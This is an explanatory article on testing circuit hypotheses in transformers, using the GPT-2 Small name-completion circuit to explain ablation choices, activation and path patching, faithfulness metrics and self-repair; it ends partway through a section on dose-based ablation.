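# Testing Circuit Hypotheses in Transformers with Ablation, Activation Unembedding and Sparse Autoencoders

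## What does a circuit claim say, and what would confirm it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but nobody writes the program it ends up running. Researchers have to work that program out from the network's parameters and its activations, the numbers it computes on a given input. They often describe what they find as a circuit, which is a subset of the network's parts, with the connections between them, that they hold responsible for a particular behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, with components or features as nodes and flows of information as edges. Anyone who proposes a circuit makes several claims at once,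 and evidence for one may not support another.

### How a transformer arrives at a prediction

Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. It is so much smaller than current models that researchers can run whole experiments on a laptop.

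At each token position the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers. The vector starts as an embedding, *e*, which encodes the token and its position. Each layer then adds two things to it, the output of its attention heads (*a*) and the output of its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP (*m*). If we leave out a normalising step, the vector after the last layer is a plain sum:

x_final = e + (a_0 + m_0) + (a_1 + m_1) + … + (a_11 + m_11)

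This running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers influence one another only through it. The sum lets a researcher ask what each term contributed to the prediction. But every layer computes its output from what earlier layers have added, so the terms are not independent.

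Attention heads move information between positions. GPT-2 Small has 12 in each layer. Each head forms a query vector at the position where it will write and compares it with the key vectors at that position and all earlier ones to produce a set of weights. The head "attends" to the positions with large weights. It sums the value vectors in proportion to their weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head reads from is separable from what it reads and writes. An earlier head can therefore affect a later one by changing the later head's queries, keys or values.

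An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return the result to the width of the residual stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons.

After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. To study why a model chose one word over another, researchers usually measure the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. The subtraction removes any effect that raises both logits equally.

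### The name-completion task

The most studied example of a circuit performs indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built prompts for this task from 15 sentence templates and lists of common names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 Small had an average logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the repeated one. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model ranked the right name above the repeated one in 99.3% of cases, but gave it an average probability of only 49%.

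A simple procedure solves the task by listing the names in the sentence, removing any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this procedure, and sort these heads into seven classes. In the usual notation, 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

| Class | Heads | Where they attend in the example | Stated role |
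|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | from "went" to the first "John" | record at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | from the second "John" to the first | signal that the name is a repeat, and where it stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | from the second "John" to "went" | give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | from the final "to" to the second "John" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
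| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | from "to" to "Mary" | copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | from "to" to "Mary" | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | varies | take over the copying if the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the logits. They ran the model on a normal prompt, replaced one head's activation with its activation from a prompt with three unrelated names, and measured how the logit difference changed. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 stood out as pushing towards the right answer. These heads put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" on average, and the more they attended to a name, the more their output raised that name's logit. To check whether they copy names in general, the team passed the vectors of many names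 through each head's value and output matrices and then through W_U. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads direct the name movers to "Mary". When the team replaced the output that the name movers received from all four S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John". Further swaps separated two signals in that output, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for its position. Reversing the position signal lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Reversing both lowered it to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The position signal appears to originate in the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering the position information in their output lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much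 as altering the S-inhibition heads themselves, while altering the name but not its position lowered it less than 8% as much.

Two classes of heads are not part of the three-step procedure. The negative name movers work against the correct answer, and Wang and colleagues speculate that they hedge the model's predictions, which would reduce the penalty for a confident mistake. The team found the backup name movers when it knocked out all three name movers and the model still did the task nearly as well. Membership in this second class is partly a matter of convention, since the team kept the eight unassigned heads whose effect after the knockout exceeded a 2% threshold. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers.

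### Why neurons make poor building blocks

An attention head is a coarse unit because it may do several jobs. Most of the name movers, including the backups, also help predict the next token in repeated sequences of random tokens, where there is no indirect object to find. MLP layers are even harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues left them intact in all their main experiments and assigned them no roles. Dividing an MLP into neurons often doesn't separate its functions, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A circuit diagram with that neuron as a node would explain very little, because nobody could tell from its activity which of the four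 had activated it.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen in very small networks trained to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but it stored additional features in overlapping directions when each was rarely active, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere.

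It is less certain whether superposition explains polysemantic neurons in real language models. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports clear cases of both superposition and single-meaning neurons in trained models. But Bricken and colleagues give a small calculation in which a neuron becomes polysemantic without superposition. Their example has one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds to only one situation, the model's average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. Barez and colleagues accordingly still class superposition as a hypothesis. Either way, researchers had reason to stop treating the neuron as the natural unit and to look for directions in activation space that each stand for one thing.

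### Five claims of rising strength

"Head 9.9 is a name mover in the circuit for this task" is a short sentence with a good deal packed into it. It helps to separate five claims:

1. The information is present in the activations.
2. The component affects the output.
3. The component plays the stated role.
4. The connections between components are as drawn.
5. The account is complete, and no rival account fits as well.

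Researchers test circuit claims with three main tools. Ablation replaces an activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average, to see how the output changes. Unembedding multiplies an internal vector by W_U, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is called an SAE feature.

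Presence is the easiest claim to establish, and also the easiest to read too much into. The word "John" enters the residual stream with its embedding, so a classifier trained on the activations there could identify it even if no later head used it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, give a less obvious example. They tested GPT-2 Small on 300 prompts of this type, and the first word it generated was the correct name on 79.7% of them. This figure is not comparable with the 99.3% above, because a model that continues with "the" fails this test even if it ranks "Mary" well above "John". They then searched 24,576 SAE features at layer 8 for any that distinguished failures from successes. The best was active on 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes.

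The feature responded to "the keys", the object in 45 of the prompts, and the model failed on 93.3% of those prompts. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the feature's contribution at every position, accuracy on the 45 prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or one fewer correct answer. Accuracy should have risen if the feature was causing the failures, so the ablation gave no evidence that it did, even though the feature closely tracked them. The test does not fully rule out a causal role, because several other features tracked the failures almost as well and the ablation left them in place.

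Measuring a component's effect on the output doesn't show what the component does. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the first MLP layer, the logit difference changed sign and the model preferred "John". So the layer matters, yet the circuit gives it no role. The layer may do something particular to names. It could equally prepare every token's vector for the layers above, in which case removing it would damage almost any task, and we would learn nothing about indirect objects from its large effect on this one.

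To support a claim about a component's role, researchers need evidence of what it reads and what it writes. For the name movers, attention patterns show what they read and the copying test shows what they write. The evidence for the duplicate-token heads is weaker. They attend from a repeated token to its earlier occurrence, even in random text, but Wang and colleagues did not have time to check whether their weights detect repetition or copy positions. The induction heads show that a role established elsewhere may not carry over to a new circuit. Induction heads usually continue a repeated pattern, so after the second "John" they would favour "went". In this circuit their output serves as a pointer to the first "John", and how this happens is still unexplained.

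Even if every head does its stated job, the S-inhibition heads could get their information from somewhere other than the duplicate-token and induction heads. Wang and colleagues tested the connections with path patching, which replaces a head's activation only along the routes to a chosen later component and leaves its other effects alone. This is much better evidence for a connection than two separate ablations would be. However, the routes may pass through MLP layers, so a line between two heads in the diagram can hide a computation that nobody has described. A line also simplifies how one head influences another. The duplicate-token heads mainly influence the S-inhibition heads' values, but two of the duplicate-token heads appeared to influence the keys as well, with the opposite effect on the answer.

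The evidence is weakest for completeness. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to do the task. A researcher who found only one could show that it reproduces the behaviour, that its parts have the right roles and that its connections are real, but would still have missed half the mechanism. Similarly, the backup heads in GPT-2 Small are hard to notice until the name movers are removed. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads reproduced the model's behaviour about as closely as the full circuit, so we can't tell from close reproduction which circuit is correct.

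The choice of prompts also limits the claim. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to each prompt so that "Mary" also occurred twice. The three-step procedure should then remove both names, leaving nothing to output. The model got worse, preferring "John" on 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of the ordinary ones. A control in which the added sentence repeated "John" instead did not have this effect. This result supports an account based on detecting duplicates, but the procedure doesn't explain why the model still preferred "Mary" on the other three quarters of the prompts. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a pattern that never occurs with the original templates and that the proposed circuit does not cover.

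## What does removing or replacing a component show?

The most direct way to test whether a head matters is to remove it and see whether the model still prefers "Mary". Because later layers still read the residual stream, researchers have to replace the head's output with something, and what the ablation shows depends a good deal on the replacement.

### What goes in the component's place

Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which removes the component's term from the sum. But zero is an arbitrary value. A component may have a large average output that later layers depend on as a constant, and removing that constant can damage the model even if the component carries no information about the task. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation on name completion and suspected this was why.

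They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the reference prompts but keeps information they all share. Every name-completion prompt contains one name twice, so if they had averaged over those prompts, the ablated head would still signal that a name was repeated. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They also took a separate average for each template, so that the word at a given position always had the same grammatical role.

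Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another prompt. This is often a harder test for a circuit than mean ablation, because a mean only withholds information from later layers, while a resampled activation may give them the wrong information. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) used mean ablation to check its circuits, but reports that in early results, circuits were much harder to keep working when the supposedly irrelevant parts were replaced with values drawn from the training data. Resampling also has the advantage that the model produces the substituted value on some input, whereas an average may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive.

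### Patching between two prompts

In activation patching, the researcher chooses the second prompt deliberately. For example, the clean prompt can be the usual sentence, in which "John" gives the drink and the answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the answer becomes "John". The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves its activations, and then runs it on the other prompt while overwriting one activation with the saved value.

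Activation patching can go in two directions, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call noising and denoising in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour comes back. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it an underrated point that the two are not symmetric.

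To compare patches, researchers put the logit difference (LD) on a common scale. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use this score for denoising:

score = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, and that restoring one head raises the corrupted value to 1. The score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch has recovered half of the behaviour. A score of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery, but the score can fall outside that range. A patched value of 4.6 would give 1.1, and −2.6 would give −0.1. The formula also works for noising, where an unpatched run scores 1 and damage lowers the score.

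A patch can score well above 0 without restoring anything. If it damaged the model so much that the model gave both names the same logit, the logit difference would be 0 and the score would be 2/6, or 0.33. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two logits separately to catch this. The score can also mislead on prompts that the model gets wrong without any patching. If the logit difference is −3 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, the denominator is −1, and a patch that pushes the model further into error, to −4, scores 2. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies the same task in a model with a different architecture, divides by the absolute value of the denominator instead, which changes this score to −2.

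Despite these problems, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than the other common measures. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so its effect on a logit is naturally additive too. Probabilities distort these additions, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Patching one head at a time is a good way to start looking for a circuit, but it can miss important parts. Zhang and Nanda applied denoising to each of GPT-2 Small's heads in turn on 500 name-completion prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Measuring the effect by logit difference, they detected both negative name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads, but only one of the three name movers. Every head they detected was in Wang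 and colleagues' circuit. Zhang and Nanda conclude that finding the whole circuit also took path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

### Patching a single connection

Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a component. Path patching limits the change to chosen routes. To find out whether the S-inhibition head 8.6 affects where the name mover 9.9 attends, a researcher would proceed as follows:

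1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a prompt with three unrelated names, and save the output of every head in both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again with 8.6 set to its output from the other prompt and all other heads held at their original outputs. Let the MLPs and normalising steps recompute. Record the query that 9.9 would now form.
3. Run the original prompt once more with 9.9's query set to the recorded value, and let everything after it respond normally.

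The drop in logit difference in the last run measures how much the model depends on this connection. No other head can have carried the effect, because step 2 held them fixed. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

The extra work is useful when two different circuits could explain the same results. Suppose components A and B both affect the output. A may act only through B, or it may act on the output directly while B reads A's signal and boosts or partly cancels it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching whole components gives the same results in both cases. Patching only the direct path from A to the output distinguishes them, since that path has an effect only in the second case.

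### Why the direction of the patch matters

In a small invented circuit, components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output directly. A and B are both on for the clean prompt and both off for the corrupted one. What we can learn from patching A depends on how C combines its inputs.

| How C combines A and B | Noising: switch A off in the clean run | Denoising: switch A on in the corrupted run |
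|---|---|---|
| AND (needs both) | behaviour breaks | nothing happens |
| OR (needs either) | nothing happens | behaviour returns |
| Adder (sums them) | behaviour weakens | behaviour partly returns |

With an AND gate, denoising A does nothing because B is still off. A researcher who ran only that experiment would conclude that A is irrelevant, although the circuit can't work without it. With an OR gate, noising A does nothing because B is still on, so a researcher who only noised A would also conclude that it is irrelevant, although A can turn the gate on by itself.

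Noising therefore tests whether A is necessary to maintain the behaviour when everything else is clean, while denoising tests whether A is sufficient to restore the behaviour when the rest of the input is corrupted. A is necessary but not sufficient in the AND gate, and sufficient but not necessary in the OR gate.

Single ablations can mislead, as they did in GPT-2 Small. When Wang and colleagues knocked out its MLP layers one at a time, only the first made much difference to name completion. When they knocked out the other eleven together, the logit difference fell to −1.1. Those eleven layers may back each other up like the inputs to an OR gate, or each may make a small, easily overlooked contribution. Either way, single ablations made them look dispensable. The name movers and their backups show a similar effect, known as self-repair. Knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit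 difference by only 5%.

A successful denoising patch finds a cross-section of the circuit, which may be a small part of the whole. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the neuron's clean activation is enough, because it already reflects everything the earlier parts did. Similarly, restoring the entire residual stream at the final position after the last layer would recover the behaviour perfectly but show nothing about how the model produced it.

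*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to programs that search for circuits automatically. Most of these programs use noising. A program that tries removing connections one by one will drop A from an OR gate, because B alone can still activate the gate. It then has to keep B, so it reports one branch where the model has two. Chen and colleagues propose running both a noising and a denoising search and comparing the results. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an adder. If one search is more sensitive than the other, some adder connections appear in only one set of results and are misclassified. In their experiments with language models, OR gates typically joined backup routes for the same function, while AND gates often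 joined routes for different functions that were all necessary.

### Testing a whole circuit

To test a proposed circuit, researchers keep the circuit and ablate the rest of the model, whereas each experiment so far has altered only one part or connection. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for such tests. Here, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F(X) is the average logit difference when only the parts in X work normally. C \ K is the circuit with the parts in K knocked out.

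- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every subset K of C.
- Minimality: for every part v of C, there should be some K, a subset of C without v, for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

The name-completion circuit keeps each of its 26 heads only at the token positions where that head has a role, which amounts to 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Wang and colleagues report that the circuit's average logit difference is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, which puts it at 3.10, or 87% of the full figure. However, an appendix to the same paper lists 2.62 for the circuit with nothing removed, which would be only 74%, so 87% is best treated as approximate.

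The circuit was also not working strictly alone, because all the MLP layers were still active and the ablated heads still supplied their average outputs. Those averages preserve whatever the reference sentences have in common, including the fact that the next word should be a name. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between "Mary" and "John", but not how the model comes to predict a name at all.

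Faithfulness proved too easy a test. The simpler 13-head circuit, which omits the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the circuit Wang and colleagues propose. The negative heads are partly responsible. Knocking both of them out of the proposed circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, well above the full model's. A circuit that leaves out some helpful heads and all the harmful ones can therefore match the model by accident. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. One proposed remedy is to compare the model's and the circuit's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, but that measure also picks up many differences unrelated to the task.

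Completeness is meant to expose such accidents by requiring the circuit and the full model to keep behaving alike when the same parts of the circuit are removed from both. A circuit that contains only one of two duplicate mechanisms would fail this test, because removing that mechanism disables the circuit while the model still has the other. Testing every subset of a 26-head circuit would take a lot of computation, since there are about 67 million. Wang and colleagues instead tested random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets built one head at a time to make the difference between the circuit and the model as large as possible.

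Wang and colleagues' circuit did well on the random subsets and the whole classes, where the 13-head circuit visibly failed. But it did badly on the subsets built by searching for a large gap, so it is incomplete by their own criterion. The worst of these subsets produced a difference of 3.09 between circuit and model, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference and about as bad as the result could be. The 13-head circuit had similarly large gaps in this search. One of the damaging subsets consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Because these subsets mix heads from several classes, it is hard to tell from them what the circuit is missing, and Wang and colleagues left the question open.

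Minimality was easier to satisfy. Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's value for some choice of K. With the other three induction heads already knocked out, removing induction head 5.5 lowered the logit difference from 2.12 to 0.97. Backup head 9.0 barely qualified, with a drop from 0.45 to 0.41. The criterion is lenient because the researcher can pick a K that makes the head seem important, and because only the size of the change counts, not its direction. For example, with name movers 9.9 and 10.0 already knocked out, removing the third, 9.6, raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. This counts in favour of keeping 9.6, even though the circuit did better without it.

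Some later researchers test completeness with less computation by removing the circuit and checking that the model can no longer do the task. This is close to testing only the case K = C in Wang and colleagues' definition. Gao and colleagues ran both this test and the usual faithfulness test on their circuits, and the models failed without the circuits. Running both makes sense because, as Chen and colleagues show, the smallest circuit that passes the faithfulness test needs only one branch of each OR gate, while the smallest that passes the removal test needs only one branch of each AND gate. A circuit can therefore pass the removal test without being able to perform the task.

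### What matched prompts leave out

A patch can only reveal components whose activations differ between the two prompts. If an activation is the same in both, copying it from one run to the other changes nothing, however much the model depends on it. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda describe patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This can locate the components that distinguish the two politicians, but not a component that represents that the answer should be a country, because both prompts call for one.

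They also list several ways to corrupt a name-completion prompt. Applied to the sentence with "Mary", "John" and "John", they look like this:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | which name is the answer, and where it stands | that one name is a repeat |
| John, Mary, Mary | which name is the answer | where the answer stands, and that one name is a repeat |
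| Mary, John, Alice | whether any name is a repeat | the first two names |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | all the names, and whether any is a repeat | the grammar of the sentence |

Neither of the first two prompts would reveal a component that only signalled "some name here is a repeat". The last prompt reveals the most, so it is the best choice for confirming a finished circuit. It is less useful for working out what a particular head does, because so much changes at once.

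Gao and colleagues describe a case in which the blind spot would hide an essential part of a circuit. In one of their tasks, a model trained on Python code has to continue a program after a variable's name. The right continuation is ".add" if the program created the variable as a set and "+=" if it created it as a string. The two programs in each pair of prompts differ only in how they create the variable, while the variable's name changes from pair to pair. Part of the circuit copies the name to the final token. Its activation varies between pairs but not within a pair, so patching between the two programs would miss it.

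Mean ablation would detect this part, because an average over the training data doesn't contain the particular name. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores by patching between matched prompts, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying when they looked inside them. We would expect this if a circuit's score partly reflects components that the circuit leaves out. Matched prompts are still valuable for narrow questions because they are precise, but researchers can mistake the components that handle one difference between two prompts for everything the model needs to do the task.

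### Which claims an ablation supports

A successful ablation directly supports the second of the five claims that a circuit hypothesis makes, that the component affects the output, at least on the prompts tested. Patching between matched prompts also supports the first claim, that the information is present. If copying an activation makes the model answer "John" where it would have answered "Mary", the activation must have carried something that distinguishes the two prompts. Zero ablation does not show this, because removing a constant that later layers rely on can do just as much damage.

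An ablation provides little evidence about the third claim, the component's role, unless the researcher designs the prompts to test it. Wang and colleagues did this for the S-inhibition heads, whose output keeps the name movers from attending to "John". They replaced these heads' outputs in the original run with outputs from sentences that had a longer opening but the same distance between the two mentions of "John". The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. The heads therefore seem to signal the distance between the two mentions rather than their positions in the sentence. Testing the fourth claim, about connections, requires path patching.

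Removing or replacing components still cannot establish the fifth claim, that the account is complete and no rival account is equally good. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a patching result shows only that changing a set of components is enough to shift the output on average. Other components might shift it just as well. The average also does not show that the model needed this set on any particular prompt, which depends on what else the researcher holds fixed. The paper endorses testing in both directions as a practical step towards closing this gap, but a component may still look unnecessary because other components took over its function during the test.

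## Why can an ablation misjudge what a component does?

An ablation's result depends on what the component normally does, but also on how the researcher ablates it and how the rest of the model responds. An important head can therefore look dispensable, and a circuit can look better or worse than it is.

### How the method changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven studies that used ablation or patching to locate a mechanism and found that no two followed the same procedure. The studies differed in how finely they divided the model, what they put in a component's place, and which token positions they altered. Some replaced a component's whole output, while others replaced only what it sends along one connection. They also differed in whether they damaged a clean run or repaired a corrupted one, and whether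 they altered the circuit or everything outside it.

Miller and colleagues then retested the name-completion circuit, which had scored 87% in Wang and colleagues' own test, under different choices.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | much higher |
| Use values from another prompt instead of averages | lower, though the difference was only statistically clear for whole heads |
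| Treat all token positions alike instead of using the ones the circuit specifies | lower |
| Average over a larger set of reference prompts | higher |
| Use only prompts that mention the repeated name first | higher than with the other order |

The result for connections is awkward because Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions. The test closest to this description gave a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit usually favored the right name more strongly than the full model did.

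A circuit's score even depends on whether we average across prompts before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the circuit scores 100% if we average first. If we compute a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 300%, which average 188%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues computed the percentages first, the score rose substantially, and it varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the individual scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore score well on average while matching the model poorly on most prompts.

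Other published circuits were just as sensitive to the choice of replacement values. One of them, in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When average values replaced all of the model's activations, it picked the right sport about a third of the time, the same as guessing. With values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the model was never right, and neither was the circuit. Those values had supplied a wrong answer, so the circuit's score of 0% doesn't show that it lacked the right one. The score also doesn't refute the researchers who proposed the circuit, who were only trying to find where the model recalls the sport.

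The clearest case comes from a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a written program, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information and breaks the model, so the connection seems to belong in the circuit. But replacing the activation with its value on another input changes nothing, which makes the connection seem irrelevant. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone doesn't define a best circuit, because the ablation partly determines the task. For GPT-2 Small, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model predict a name at all, and replacing activations with their averages if the circuit only has to choose between two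 names.

*Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) makes the replacement value less arbitrary by searching for the constant that least reduces the model's average performance when it replaces the component's output on every prompt. Zero and the average are also constants, so neither can do less damage, and a researcher can't blame the remaining loss on a poor choice of constant. The researcher still has to make the other choices in the ablation, though. The best constant also depends on the prompts and, like an average, can supply information that they all share.

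### Measuring self-repair

Later layers can react to an ablation and compensate for it, whatever replacement value is used. The backup heads that take over when the name movers are ablated are one example of this self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) reported similar compensation when they ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model during factual recall.

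Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by subtracting the expected change in the correct token's logit from the observed change. The expected change comes from the head's direct effect, which is the amount that its own output adds to that logit. Suppose this amount is 0.5. Replacing the output with an unrelated one should then lower the logit by about 0.5 if nothing else changes. If the logit falls by only 0.2, we get:

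self-repair = observed change − expected change = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

The rest of the model compensates for 0.3 of the 0.5, or 60%. Ablation alone would therefore put the head's contribution at 0.2, less than half of what it adds directly.

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, but it was rarely complete and varied widely between tokens. For the same head, the repair could be negligible on one token and larger than the head's direct effect on another, where removing the head improved the prediction. They doubted that such a noisy process had a single clear mechanism.

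They were less worried about the effect on circuit research, because a researcher usually needs to know whether a head matters, and a few heads matter so much more than the rest that partial repair won't hide them. Repair is more likely to hide borderline heads, and heads used in narrow tasks such as name completion, where it can be nearly complete.

### Where the repair comes from

Some of the repair in the name-completion circuit comes from heads that normally lower the right answer's logit. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of the two negative name movers, head 10.7, on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour "love", a word that has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". They call this copy suppression. When they removed everything the head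 does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

In the name-completion task, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 lowers the logit of "Mary". If a researcher knocks out the name movers, head 10.7 has less to suppress and lowers the logit less, which makes up for part of the loss. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each component's contribution to the logit difference rose after the knockout. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise across all components that come after the name movers in the model.

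The backup name movers respond in the opposite way. They attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, so after the knockout they attend to it more and copy it themselves. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts "Mary", most of the backup heads behaved much as before. Some other part of that output must therefore suppress them, but it is unclear which.

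MLP neurons can produce the same effect as the negative heads. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found that a few neurons often account for much of it. In Llama-7B, they ablated one late head on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. On more than 40% of those tokens, a single neuron restored at least 10% of that effect. But different neurons did this on different prompts. For a head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

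Some self-repair involves no head or neuron at all. Before unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number, S, that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. With no other changes downstream, the correct token's logit changes by:

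(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution.

The replacement value matters here too. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The divisor shrank on 91% of those tokens when they used activations from other text as the replacement, on 99% when they used an average, and on all of them when they used zero. They estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe it as a share of the self-repair, which is a different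 quantity.

### Treating an ablation as a dose

In copy suppression and anti-erasure, the later component was already opposing the earlier one before anyone intervened. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in the preprint *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general works this way. A single deletion can't test this idea because it gives only two measurements, one from the intact model and one from the altered model. A component that switches on when another fails could produce the same two measurements as one that responds in proportion all along. To distinguish these cases, the team varied the size of the intervention.

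In their main task, a model judges whether a factual statement is true or false. Every true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. They measured the model's margin, which is the average logit of the right answer words minus that of the wrong ones. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, responsible for just over half of this margin.

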